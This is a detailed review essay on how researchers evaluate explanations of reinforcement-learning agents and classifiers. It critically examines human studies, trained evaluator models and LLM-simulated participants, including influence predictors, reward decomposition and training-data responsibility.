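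The last task is to rely on the agent only when it is right. Suppose an agent makes 100 additions, of which 80 are good. Without explanations, a designer keeps 60 good additions and rejects 10 bad ones, so she makes 70 right decisions. With explanations, she keeps 66 good additions but rejects only 2 bad ones. She trusts the agent more but makes only 68 right decisions. Researchers therefore have to count good and bad actions separately. None of the studies below did this, although several asked people how much they trusted the agent.

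### Turning rewards into a sentence

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a robot goes down around a wall when its user expected it to take the shorter way up. The trained agent has only a number for each action, and the number for "down" is higher. The paper's system produces the explanation "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer."

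The system needs extra networks, called influence predictors, that train beside the agent. Developers first sort the rewards by source, such as reaching the goal or falling down the stairs, and each source gets its own predictor. The predictors learn from the same recorded steps as the agent but have no say in what it does. For source c, the predictor learns

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, ·).

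This resembles the Q-learning rule for the braking car, except that r_c includes only rewards from source c and the absolute value bars make penalties positive. U_c therefore measures how much influence source c has in a given situation, whether the source is good or bad. In the simpler of two test environments, γ was 0.5, so a danger with a penalty of 1 had an influence of 1 from one step away, 0.5 from two steps and 0.25 from three.

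When the user asks why the agent didn't go up, a simulator plays out both routes to the end. For each predictor, the program takes the highest value in each situation and averages these values along each route. Suppose the upper route passes the stairs at distances of four, three, two, three and four steps. The values are then 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which average 0.25. If the lower route always stays five steps away, its average is about 0.06. The program assigns the stairs to the upper route and leaves out any source whose averages are similar on both routes. It then fills in a template with a phrase, such as "fall down stairs", that the developers attached to the penalty in advance.

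For longer tasks, the program considers only the chosen action and the next five steps, and lists the strongest influences within that window. Alabdulkarim and colleagues used this version with 15 predictors and an agent called Jade in Crafter, a 2D game modelled on Minecraft. One explanation of why Jade collected wood in a sparse forest listed her next priorities as building a table, making a stone pickaxe and getting stones. It contrasted this with a dense forest, where she would have had to protect her health and deal with zombies.

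### How closely the predictors follow the agent

The researchers tested whether the predictors could reproduce the agent's choices. In the simpler environment, a grid with one goal and some dangerous shapes, they subtracted the danger predictor's value from the goal predictor's for each action and picked the action with the highest result. This matched the agent's action 72 per cent of the time, rising to 83 per cent where the influences were above 0.1 and to over 90 per cent at higher thresholds. In Crafter, the same method matched 73 per cent of actions. A classifier that received only the predictors' values picked the right one of Jade's 11 possible actions 61 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for guessing.

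The Crafter predictors' values, added together with those for bad sources subtracted, also differed from the agent's own estimate of future reward by only about 3 per cent. This is limited evidence that the individual values are accurate. The agent's total reward is the sum of the rewards from all sources, so networks that learn about each source from the same data should produce estimates that add up to roughly the agent's own. Errors in the individual values, which the explanations depend on, can also cancel out in the total.

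The predictors are probably least reliable where users need them. Alabdulkarim and colleagues point out that both the agent and the predictors make more errors in situations the agent rarely visited in training. A user who asks "why not up?" is asking about a route the agent avoids, and if the agent learned to avoid it early, it may rarely have visited it.

### Training, or a model of it

The sentence about the stairs describes what a second model, trained on the agent's experience, predicts about the two routes. That model combines all the agent's falls, whether one or a thousand, into one value for each situation and action. The sentence doesn't mention anything that happened in training, so it is not a training-history explanation in the strict sense, even though the name "Experiential Explanations" suggests an account of the agent's past.

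It doesn't describe the agent's own calculation either, and the researchers themselves place the predictors "outside the black box". Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, studied a more direct approach called reward decomposition. Their agent has a separate network for each type of reward and chooses its action by adding up the results:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

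The bars show users the values that decide the action. An influence predictor can show something rather different. Because its formula takes the maximum over next actions, the danger predictor in the grid measures how quickly an agent heading straight for the danger could reach it, not how likely the agent is to end up there. The agent also used a discount factor of 0.99, while the predictor used 0.5. A danger ten steps away keeps 91 per cent of its weight under the agent's factor but only 0.2 per cent under the predictor's.

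Alabdulkarim and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the predictors agree with the agent, which is weaker than showing that the penalty for the stairs caused the detour. To test whether it did, they could have retrained the agent without the penalty and checked whether it then went up. They don't report doing this, though it would be easy in a small grid.

### Predicting the agent in two games

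Their first study took place in the grid. The agent, a red triangle, had to reach a green square, and 81 people recruited online guessed whether it would go up or down in three layouts. The first layout was rigged. Whichever way a participant guessed, the program then decided which shape was dangerous so that the guess was wrong. After that, the dangerous shapes stayed the same. Participants saw the correct route after each guess, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation. Converted from percentages into people, the results for the other two layouts were as follows:

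| Explanation | Second layout right | Third layout right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | 19 of 21 | 20 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Average Q-value of each route | 17 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Heatmap of the agent's values | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant. The lead over the Q-values and the heatmap could be due to chance in groups this small.

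The sentences helped people in a new layout, which is the harder kind of prediction. But participants only had to remember which shapes were dangerous, and the sentences named those shapes, while the Q-values and the heatmap didn't. A developer who knows the rewards could have written "the blue squares carry a penalty" without training any predictors. Alabdulkarim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their sentences with other verbal explanations, so we can't tell how much the predictors contributed.

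The second study, in Crafter, had 96 participants in three groups of 32. The researchers disguised the pictures so that knowing Minecraft wouldn't help. Trees looked like rocks, for example, and zombies looked like ducks. Participants guessed one decision, saw their group's explanation and then predicted a later decision. With Experiential Explanations, the share of correct answers rose from 41 to 72 per cent. It stayed at 28 per cent in the group that saw the agent's value for each option, and fell from 38 to 34 per cent in the group that saw no explanation. The Experiential Explanations group's lead was significant.

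Participants also ranked the influences on Jade's first decision by importance. Their average squared error was 1.19 with Experiential Explanations, 3.09 with the agent's values and 3.63 without an explanation.

These tasks were close to reading comprehension, because the explanation had just listed the main influences on the first decision and the correct prediction was the option linked to the strongest one. The researchers argue that the sentences didn't give the answers away, because many participants also drew on other ideas. But people can overlook an answer they have been given. The study shows that non-experts can use a plain statement of what an agent will prioritise, which is more than they managed with a bare number. It doesn't show that they could predict what Jade would do in a situation the statement didn't cover.

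Some participants did well without feeling that they understood Jade. One who answered every question correctly wrote that "her motivation doesn't make sense to me", and another thought the explanations covered what she was doing "but not necessarily why". Others made up stories, including one about "evil robot ducks". Only the rating for sufficient detail differed significantly between groups. The paper interprets this difference as favouring Experiential Explanations, but they averaged 3.33, compared with 4.06 for the agent's values. Unless a lower number meant a better rating, the result favours the agent's values.

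### When people can describe an agent but not predict it

The reward bars gave people a better general understanding of an agent but did not clearly improve their predictions. Anderson and colleagues tested the bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom majored in computer science or had taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. One group saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither. Participants guessed each attack before seeing any explanation of it.

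When participants described the agent's method at the end, those who had seen both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither. But no group got better at predicting attacks over the session. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation, and at three decision points the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. The extra information also slowed people down, and the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

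Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent oddly expected heavy penalties for damaging its allies, even when it was about to attack an enemy. The researchers traced this to its training, when it sometimes attacked at random to explore and so hit its own side. It stopped attacking at random after training, but its estimates still included those penalties. The reward bars didn't show this cause. An explanation that mentioned the random attacks might have helped more people understand the agent's expectation, though the study didn't test one.

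### Guessing an image classifier's answer

The only large test of responsibility with non-experts used an image classifier, so it had no sequence of actions and no behaviour to correct. Khadivpour and colleagues trained a network to sort pictures into birds, cats, dogs, aircraft and cars. Each of 300 crowdworkers compared two of six kinds of explanation of the network and also had to guess its answers. Three kinds showed training images chosen by responsibility, influence functions or similarity. The other three, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, highlighted what mattered in the picture being classified.

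Participants first saw five pictures with the correct class, the network's answer and both explanations. They then saw five new pictures with both explanations and guessed which class the network had chosen. They earned $3, plus 20 cents for every correct guess. At the end, they chose which explanation was easier to understand and which they preferred.

| Explanation | Average accuracy of all who saw it (%) | Times preferred | Accuracy of those who preferred it (%) |
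|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar training image | 64.8 | 51 | 81.5 |
| Responsibility | 62.6 | 53 | 83.6 |
| LIME | 56.2 | 45 | 50.0 |
| SHAP | 55.4 | 47 | 53.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.8 | 59 | 47.5 |
| Influence functions | 50.2 | 42 | 42.7 |

The network had misclassified half of the pictures each participant saw, so someone who ignored the explanations and named the animal or vehicle in each picture would score about 50 per cent. That is the right baseline, rather than the 20 per cent expected from guessing blindly among five classes. Participants scored about 13 percentage points above the 50 per cent baseline with responsibility explanations, and about 15 points above it with the most similar training image.

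Both kinds of training image revealed the network's answer. The nearest-neighbour baseline always picked its image from the class that the network had predicted, so a picture of a dog meant that the network had answered "dog". Khadivpour and colleagues write that the responsibility images revealed the class too. Anyone who realised this could have scored 100 per cent. If everyone else just named what they saw in the picture being classified, only about 25 to 30 per cent of the answers came from reading the class off the training image, so most participants seem to have missed the simplest use of the explanation.

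The researchers say the images chosen by influence functions also revealed the class, but people who saw them did no better than someone naming the picture. Both responsibility and the nearest-neighbour baseline did significantly better than influence functions. The researchers suspect that participants had more trouble seeing how the influence-function images related to the picture they were judging. A visible resemblance may have helped people trust the images as a clue to the class.

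The researchers conclude that responsibility may help people understand the network more than existing methods do. They also think the most similar image only showed people the class and didn't help them understand what the network had learned. That may be true, but the same objection applies to responsibility, because the task can't separate knowing the answer from understanding the network. A caption with the network's answer would have beaten every method in the table. The most similar images generally didn't improve the performance of the evaluator models in the same paper, but that can't settle the question either.

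The last column looks much better for responsibility, but it covers only participants who preferred that explanation. They may have preferred it because they had worked out how to get the answer from it. Preference was also a poor guide to performance, since Grad-CAM was the most popular method and the participants who preferred it scored below 50 per cent.

The paper reports 75 viewers per explanation although its design implies 100, which is a problem here too. It also mentions 100 predictions per method, but 100 people guessing five pictures each would make 500. These discrepancies don't change the averages, but they make it harder to judge how certain the differences are.

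A fairer test of training history could have participants study explained decisions and then predict new ones without explanations. The comparison group would see similar images from the same predicted class. If participants given responsibility explanations still predicted better, their advantage would have to come from something other than the class label or visual similarity.

### Finding out what went wrong

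In two studies of agents, non-experts tried to diagnose failures, with opposite results. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, explained crashes on a simulated highway by searching for a slightly different series of actions that would have avoided them. They showed 60 people ten crashes. Half learned which earlier action to change and what the car should have done instead, such as slowing down. The other half learned only which action to change. All then saw nine new crashes without explanations.

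Adding an alternative action to the explanations made no difference to how well participants did. They identified the right action in 42.6 per cent of cases with the fuller explanations and 42.2 per cent with the simpler ones. They found a way to prevent the crash in 17.0 and 18.5 per cent of cases respectively. Yet participants who saw the fuller explanations rated them as significantly more useful and were more confident that they understood the car. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying. Since every participant saw some explanation, the study can't show whether the simpler ones helped.

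*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) reports a large benefit. Its 70 participants watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee in four scenarios in which someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. All participants saw a video and four snapshots. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of how the surroundings should have looked for the robot to act correctly. The pictures came from a model trained to predict each situation from the one that followed it. Participants chose which object had been changed and what had happened to it, with a one-in-sixteen chance of guessing both correctly. They got both right in 65 per cent of cases with the pictures and 27 per cent without.

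The two studies' results may differ because of when people saw the explanations. Participants saw the coffee pictures for the same failure they were diagnosing, so they could compare the expected kitchen with the real one. In the highway study, they had to work out a general lesson from ten crashes and apply it to new ones. Predicting attacks in the strategy game also required people to apply earlier explanations to new situations, and there too they didn't improve with practice. People did succeed at this in the small grid, but they only had to remember which shapes were dangerous.

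The coffee robot was also unusually easy to explain in this way. Singh and colleagues trained it in an unchanging environment so that any alteration would confuse it. The picture of what it expected therefore probably resembled what it had seen in training, and an ordinary image from the training log might have worked just as well. That would be a simple training-history explanation: "in training, the cow was always here." No single picture would work for an agent trained in thousands of different kitchens.

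Participants who saw the pictures also reported more trust in the system, although it had failed in all four scenarios. They may have trusted the reports about the robot rather than the robot. But if explaining a failure makes people trust the robot more, they may step in too late the next time it fails.

### Correcting an agent

None of these studies let people change an agent and then checked whether it behaved better. The highway study came closest, but its participants only chose a different action for a crash that had already happened. Alabdulkarim and colleagues suggest that someone who learns that a robot avoids stairs could block the stairs off, and Singh and colleagues hope that users will learn to rearrange a robot's surroundings. Both ideas suit people who can't retrain the agent, but neither team tested its idea.

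An explanation that names a training experience suggests a different correction, removing that experience and retraining. This will work only if the experience affected the action, so an unfaithful explanation would soon prove useless. In the level editor, researchers could ask designers which of several old sessions to delete to stop the agent adding floating Goombas. One group would choose among sessions picked by an attribution method, and another among sessions that merely looked similar. Engineers would then retrain the agent on the remaining sessions, and the researchers could count the floating Goombas in new levels.

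## Estimating usefulness from recorded sessions and trained evaluators

Studies with participants are slow and expensive, and they can usually compare only a few kinds of explanation. Researchers have therefore looked for less expensive ways to estimate whether an explanation would help someone. They can compute explanations for sessions that people have already completed and check whether these would have pointed people toward the right answer, or they can train a second model to do the participant's task.

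### Old levels and the agent's next addition

In 2020, Khadivpour and Guzdial used recorded sessions to get some evidence for their method before running a study with designers. They treated the responsible level as an approximation of the agent's goal, so the level would help a designer predict the agent only if the agent's next addition looked like part of it. For each recorded turn, they found the responsible level and compared it with what the agent added on the following turn. They made the same comparison for 20 randomly chosen training levels.

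Their measure, the local overlap ratio, uses every three-by-three patch of squares that isn't empty:

overlap = (patches in the addition that also occur in the level) / (all patches in the addition).

Two patches match only if they are identical, and each patch in the level can match only one patch in the addition.

Suppose the agent adds two Goombas, far apart, on ground that the designer has already built. The addition contains only the Goombas, not the ground. Each Goomba appears in nine overlapping patches, once in every position, so the addition has 18 patches. One old level has a single Goomba standing on a long strip of ground. Six of the nine patches around it don't match because they also contain ground, so the overlap is 3/18, or 0.17. Another old level has a single Goomba surrounded by empty air. All nine of its patches match, so the overlap is 9/18, or 0.5. The level with the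 Goomba in the air scores three times as high, although the level with the Goomba on the ground looks more like the designer's screen.

Khadivpour and Guzdial had two sets of recordings, one of mostly inexperienced users working with three older level-generating programs and one of published game designers working with the trained agent. They kept only the turns that led to an addition of more than ten components, which left 38 of 242 turns in one set and 46 of 69 in the other.

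| Recorded partner | Turns | Responsible level beat random levels | Mean overlap, responsible level | Mean overlap, random levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three older programs | 38 | 78.94% | 0.4653 | 0.3841 |
| Trained agent | 46 | 67.29% | 0.2880 | 0.2472 |

The percentages correspond to 30 of 38 turns and probably 31 of 46, although that would be 67.39 per cent. The paper doesn't specify whether the responsible level had to beat the average of the 20 random levels or every one of them. The published means suggest it was the average, in which case a level chosen at random would beat it about half the time. Chance would rarely produce results this good, but turns from the same session are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the counts suggest.

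The size of the advantage is hard to judge. Khadivpour and Guzdial write that a difference of 0.04 means 20 more matching patches, which they consider a large perceptual difference. But that would require an addition with about 500 patches, and the whole 40-by-15 stretch of level has only 494. An addition of 11 scattered components has at most 99 patches, so a difference of 0.04 would be about four patches.

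The stronger result also concerns actions that the agent never took. The older programs made the additions in those 38 turns, but the responsible levels came from the reinforcement-learning agent's training log. Nothing in that agent's training could have caused another program to add a Goomba. Khadivpour and Guzdial interpret success here as a sign that their agent is a good surrogate for the other programs. The old levels could still have helped someone predict those programs, since an explanation can be useful without being faithful, but the result provides little evidence of how well the method explains its own agent.

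### Additions that designers reversed

The recordings also show designers reversing earlier decisions. A designer might keep a Goomba and later delete it, or delete it and then put it back. Khadivpour and Guzdial suspected that some of these reversals happened because the designer lacked context for the agent's action, and that seeing the level responsible for it might have prevented them.

To test this, they compared the level just before the agent made the addition with the level at the moment of the reversal. They then calculated how much the changes made in between, by either the designer or the agent, overlapped with the responsible level. They reasoned that if the responsible level resembled those changes, it might have shown the designer earlier what eventually changed her mind.

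| Recorded partner | Reversed decisions | Responsible level beat random levels | Mean overlap, responsible level | Mean overlap, random levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three older programs | 29 | 65.51% | 0.1717 | 0.1647 |
| Trained agent | 59 | 59.32% | 0.2665 | 0.2328 |

These percentages correspond to 19 of 29 and 35 of 59. If every comparison were a coin toss, results at least this good would occur about one time in 15 for the first and one time in 10 for the second. With the older programs, the mean overlaps are almost the same.

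A high overlap also doesn't indicate what the designer would have done, because the same score counts as support for both deleting an addition and keeping it. In 78 of the 88 reversals, she first kept an addition and later deleted it, so seeing the old level would have had to lead her to delete it sooner. But if the changes in between included more Goombas, a level full of Goombas would overlap well with them and might lead her to keep the doubtful one. In the other ten, she first deleted an addition and later put it back, so seeing the old level would have had to lead her to keep it.

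Not every reversal is a mistake, either. A Goomba may fit when the agent adds it but no longer fit after the designer rebuilds that part of the level.

### Random levels as a comparison

None of the people in the recordings saw a responsible level, so we can't tell from either evaluation what a designer would have noticed in one or done about it. Khadivpour and Guzdial acknowledge that a study with people would be the natural test, and that people might find meaning in a level that the overlap ratio doesn't measure.

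A random level is also a weak baseline. Fuller levels have more patches that can match, and the responsible levels may have been fuller than average. At most eight responsible levels were used, so a few very full ones could account for much of the advantage. Random levels with a similar number of patches would be a better control.

The most important missing comparison is with a nearest-neighbour baseline, which would pick the training level that looks most like the one on the designer's screen. An agent that continues existing patterns will often add things found in similar levels, so this baseline might overlap with the next addition just as well as the explanation does. The existing recordings are enough to test this.

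The evaluations are more informative for ruling out methods. If responsible levels had matched the agent's next additions no better than random levels did, there would be little point in showing them to designers as a hint of what the agent will add next.

### A model that predicts another model's mistakes

The 2020 paper suggests that a second AI agent could stand in for the human partner. In 2022, Khadivpour and colleagues tried something similar with classifiers. Their evaluator model receives an input, such as a picture, and an explanation, then predicts whether the classifier labeled the input correctly. If explanations make these predictions more accurate, the researchers take this as a sign that the explanations may help people too.

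For the image test, they trained a network to sort small pictures into ten classes. It was right only 60 per cent of the time, which suited the purpose because an evaluator needs mistakes to learn from. They collected all its mistakes on 20,000 validation pictures, added an equal number of correct answers, and trained a simple network with one filter layer as the evaluator. In each version of the test, they attached a different kind of explanation to every picture, namely a training image chosen by responsibility, influence functions or similarity. The text test used film reviews that a network had classified as positive or negative. The evaluators' accuracy was as follows:

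| Explanation | Images | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 0.641 | 0.747 |
| Influence functions | 0.612 | Not tested |
| Most similar training example | 0.582 | 0.626 |
| None | 0.586 | 0.686 |

On images, responsibility has a real lead. The published precision and recall imply that the classifier was right on half the test pictures, so guessing would score 0.5. Up to about 8,000 pictures were available for such a balanced test, and if the researchers used them all, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Retraining the evaluators with other random seeds could still change the gaps, and the paper doesn't report doing so. The most similar images lowered the evaluator's accuracy by only 0.4 points on this task, too little to distinguish from no effect, although Khadivpour and colleagues describe these images as "actively harmful" to the evaluator.

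The review test set has only 150 items, so each accuracy has a standard error of 3.5 to 4 percentage points. The evaluator was right about 103 reviews without an explanation, 112 with responsibility and 94 with the most similar review. Both differences of nine reviews could easily be due to chance.

The reviews present a more serious problem, which becomes visible if we work back from the published precision, recall and accuracy to the number of reviews in each category:

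| Explanation | Correct answers marked right | Mistakes marked right | Correct answers marked wrong | Mistakes marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 112 | 35 | 3 | 0 |
| Most similar review | 74 | 18 | 38 | 20 |
| None | 52 | 20 | 27 | 51 |

With responsibility explanations, the evaluator marked 147 of the 150 answers correct and caught none of the mistakes. It would have scored slightly higher, 0.767, by marking every answer correct. The rows contain different numbers of correct answers (115, 112 and 79), so the three evaluators seem to have been given different mixes of right and wrong answers. In the last row, marking every answer correct would have scored only 0.527. The evaluator without explanations scored 0.686 on that row and was the only one of the three to do better than marking every answer correct.

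The review results therefore give no evidence that responsibility helps anyone predict a model's mistakes. A shortage of training data may partly explain this. The classifier was right about 73 per cent of the time, so it probably misclassified about 40 of the 150 validation reviews. A balanced training set would then have had only about 80 reviews, which is very few for a neural network learning from text.

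### Where people and the evaluator disagree

Khadivpour and colleagues could check their evaluator against people because the same paper includes the study in which 300 crowdworkers guessed a classifier's answers. The pictures, the classifier and the question were different, since people named the predicted class instead of judging whether the prediction was right. These are the results for the three methods that both tests covered:

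| Explanation | Evaluator's accuracy on images | People's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 0.641 | 62.6 |
| Influence functions | 0.612 | 50.2 |
| Most similar training image | 0.582 | 64.8 |

The most similar image ranked last with the evaluator and first with people. Among people, its lead over responsibility was small, but it was significantly better than influence functions, which the evaluator had ranked above it. Responsibility was better than influence functions in both tests, and this was the only comparison with the same result in both.

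Khadivpour and colleagues write in their results section that the human results "seem to validate" the evaluator. In their discussion they are more cautious and concede that the human results complicate this conclusion. They argue that the most similar images only revealed the predicted class. If so, the evaluator ranked the methods correctly and people scored well for the wrong reason.

But the responsibility images also revealed the class, so the researchers can't count the human results as support for the evaluator when the two agree and discount them when they don't.

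Another, simpler explanation for the evaluator's result is that a network with one filter layer probably couldn't recognise cats and dogs well enough to compare the two images. The most similar image showed the predicted class, so a viewer who recognised both animals could tell that the prediction was right if they matched and wrong if they didn't. The attached image therefore contained enough information for a perfect score, yet the evaluator did no better with it than without it. People already know what cats and dogs look like, so they can use information that such an evaluator misses.

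The evaluator ranked the methods wrongly for the people in this study. A developer who used it to choose an image to help people guess this kind of classifier's answers would have rejected the one that helped them most. Neither test shows which method best conveys what a network has learned.

Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, found a similar conflict for maps that highlight parts of a picture. When people classified images with a model's help, the maps were no more effective than the nearest training examples. In telling dog breeds apart, people who saw the maps and worked with the model did worse than the model alone. The usual automatic scores for such maps correlated poorly with how well people and the model performed together.

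### Taking the explanation away before the test

An evaluator that sees the explanation during the test may simply extract the answer from it. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, prevent this by showing explanations only during training. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model from examples of the teacher's answers, with or without explanations, and then has to predict the teacher's answers to new inputs without any explanations. If A is the share of new answers that the student predicts correctly, then

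value of the explanations = A(trained with explanations) − A(trained without them).

Pruthi and colleagues checked whether an explanation could do well in the student-teacher test just by giving away the teacher's answer. In film reviews, they highlighted the first tenth of the words if the teacher's answer was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. An evaluator that saw these highlights at test time could score 100 per cent. The highlights didn't help in the student-teacher test, and in one set-up they lowered the student's accuracy from 92.6 to 88.3 per cent.

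Pruthi and colleagues compared seven real methods, each of which highlighted a tenth of the words in a review. Attention, which picks the words that the teacher weighted most heavily, did best overall. To see whether the ranking depended on the student, they repeated the test with several kinds of student and two ways of learning from the highlights. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.52, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. When they changed only the settings of one kind of student, the correlation was 0.95.

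They then gave 30 crowdworkers a similar task. Each person saw 40 reviews with the teacher's answers and highlighted words, and had to guess the teacher's answers to 20 others without highlights. The teacher was wrong about half the reviews, so people couldn't do well just by judging the reviews. The table compares their accuracy with that of one student model trained on 2,000 reviews. LIME, one of the methods in the table, picks the words to highlight by fitting a simple model to the teacher's behaviour on altered versions of the review.

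| Highlighted words | Student model (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 95.2 | 69 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 68 |
| Random | 92.4 | 75 |

People did best with random highlights, but none of the differences between the three groups was significant. With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People also had 40 examples to learn from, while attention improved the student's score by less than three points even after 2,000 examples. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not definitely help people predict the model. Their student ranking may be correct for students that can study thousands of examples, but the results with people do not support it.

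Their design would also suit the level editor. A student network could learn from recorded turns, each paired with its responsible level, and then predict additions in new sessions without seeing any old levels. A second student would learn from the most similar levels instead. This test could show whether responsible levels contain information that carries over to new situations.

### Simulating the task that participants will get

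Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, stay closer to the conditions of a human study. They train a network to answer the questions participants would be asked, using exactly the information participants would receive, and then test it on new questions of the same kind. Unlike Pruthi and colleagues, they leave the explanations visible during the test if participants would also see them then. They intend the results to help researchers choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace the human study.

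They compared simulated and human results on three tasks. They ran two of the human studies themselves, with 20 people for each kind of explanation. In one of these, people saw a piece of furniture and a model's price for it, then decided whether the model's price would rise if the furniture were longer. The explanations, from LIME and two other methods, SHAP and GAM, gave each measurement an importance score. Random guessing would be right half the time.

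| Explanation | Simulated participant (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 |
| SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 |
| GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 |
| None | 60.3 | 48.6 |

LIME was far ahead in the simulation and significantly ahead among people. The other three came out in opposite orders, but the differences between them were small in the simulation and not significant among people. This table supports Chen and colleagues' warning that small differences in a simulation may not carry over.

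In the other human study, people looked at charts of a model's behaviour and decided whether its training data contained a particular error. The simulated participant scored 100 per cent with SHAP or GAM, 76 per cent with LIME and 67 per cent with only the model's predictions. People scored 67 per cent with SHAP, 64 per cent with GAM, 48 per cent with LIME and 41 per cent with only the predictions. They did significantly better with SHAP and GAM than with the other two, so the large gaps in the simulated results again appeared in the human results.

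For the remaining task, predicting a model's output, Chen and colleagues used human results from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. Both people and the simulated participant did best with LIME, second best with a method called Anchors and worst with no explanation. For people, only the difference between LIME and no explanation was significant. Part of LIME's advantage may have come from leakage, since its explanation included an estimate of the model's output. Without this estimate and other extra figures, the simulated participant's accuracy after 16 examples fell from 94 to 86 per cent, still above the 82 per cent it reached with no explanation.

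These simulations matched people better than the other two approaches did, but they measure whether an explanation contains the information needed for a task, not whether people can find and use it. In the furniture study, some people learned to use the LIME scores and others didn't, so people averaged only 69 per cent, while the simulation reached almost 100. A poor simulated result is therefore a better reason to drop an explanation than a good one is to adopt it.

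A simulation can also produce a poor result for an explanation that helps people. When Chen and colleagues replaced their network with a model based on decision trees, it scored 48 per cent with LIME after 16 furniture examples and 99.6 per cent after 64. A researcher who had stopped at 16 would have rejected LIME, the only explanation that helped people. The film-review evaluator, trained on about 80 examples, may have had a similar problem.

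None of the explanations that Chen and colleagues tested referred to a training example. For the level designer, a simulated participant would receive the current level and an old one, and predict the agent's next addition. Researchers could train several kinds of network on growing numbers of recorded turns, with the old level chosen by responsibility, by similarity or at random. If levels chosen by responsibility never led to better predictions than levels chosen by similarity, they probably wouldn't help a designer predict the next addition either. If they led to much better predictions, it would be worth asking designers to try the same task.

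## Simulated users and small human samples

The evaluators that Chen and colleagues trained start with no knowledge of the world, so they may need many examples to find a connection that people see at once. Because a large language model already has a lot of everyday knowledge and can follow written instructions, researchers can simply ask it to play a participant.

### Asking a language model to play a participant

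For the level editor, the prompt could describe a person who designs game levels and has no training in machine learning. It would include the unfinished level, the agent's last addition and an old level from the agent's training, and the model would have to predict which of four additions the agent will make next. Researchers send the same prompt many times. The answers vary because the model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. They also run the prompt with a different old level or with none, and compare how often the predictions are correct in each case.

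*ConSim* (2025) uses LLMs as simulated users ("user-LLMs") to measure how well concept-based explanations help a reader predict a model's output. It presents them as an approximation that can show whether a human study is worth paying for, not as a replacement for one.

Simulated users can also be trained on human data. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collected people's decisions about texts that came with explanations. A language model turns each text and its explanation into 5,120 numbers, from which five small networks learn to predict what share of people will make each decision. This bases the simulation on how people actually behaved, but it requires a human study first.

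### How closely simulated answers match real ones

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues were the first to repeat a user study of explanations with language models in place of people. Later comparisons have produced mixed results.

In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a network that sorts iris flowers into two species by their measurements. They asked 38 people, mostly researchers and students, to name the species with LIME scores, with similar training examples or without an explanation. They also ran the language models GPT-4o and Mistral 38 times each on the same tasks. People's accuracy differed significantly depending on whether they had an explanation, but GPT-4o's did not, so a developer who tested only GPT-4o would have concluded that the explanations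 didn't affect performance.

GPT-4o's ratings had the opposite problem. People rated LIME and the similar examples about equally, but GPT-4o rated them significantly differently on all five scales. The statistical test divides the variation between kinds of explanation by the variation among answers about the same kind. This ratio was between 22 and 29 for people and between 5,000 and 6,100 for GPT-4o. On a five-point scale, a ratio that high means that GPT-4o's 38 runs gave almost identical ratings, as if one participant had answered 38 times.

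Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, directly tested how well people predict a model's behaviour. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and GPT-4's answer, which was attributed to a "robot". They then predicted the robot's answer to a related question, first without seeing its explanation of the original answer and then with it. The explanations raised the accuracy of 28 people from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

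Language models that did the same task gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. These figures aren't fully comparable with the human ones, because they cover more questions and the models could decline to guess. On the questions that people also answered, the language model made the same prediction as the person only about 60 per cent of the time, when random guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and models. This is true on average, but a developer who relied on the models to predict the benefit to people would expect a large one when the actual benefit was very small.

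The broadest comparison comes from Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. They adapted five published human studies and gave them to 14 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemma and Qwen. For each study, they calculated the rank correlation between each model's ordering of the explanations and the human ordering.

| Task in the human study | What the researchers ranked | Average correlation |
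|---|---|---|
| Improving a classifier by editing its training data | 3 kinds of explanation | 0.57 |
| Learning a rule and applying it to new cases | 3 kinds | 0.71 |
| Making decisions with a model's advice | 3 conditions | 0.67 |
| Rating advice after a loan rejection | 200 plans, by size of change | 0.51 |
| Rating interest in a recommended film | 6 kinds | 0.76 |

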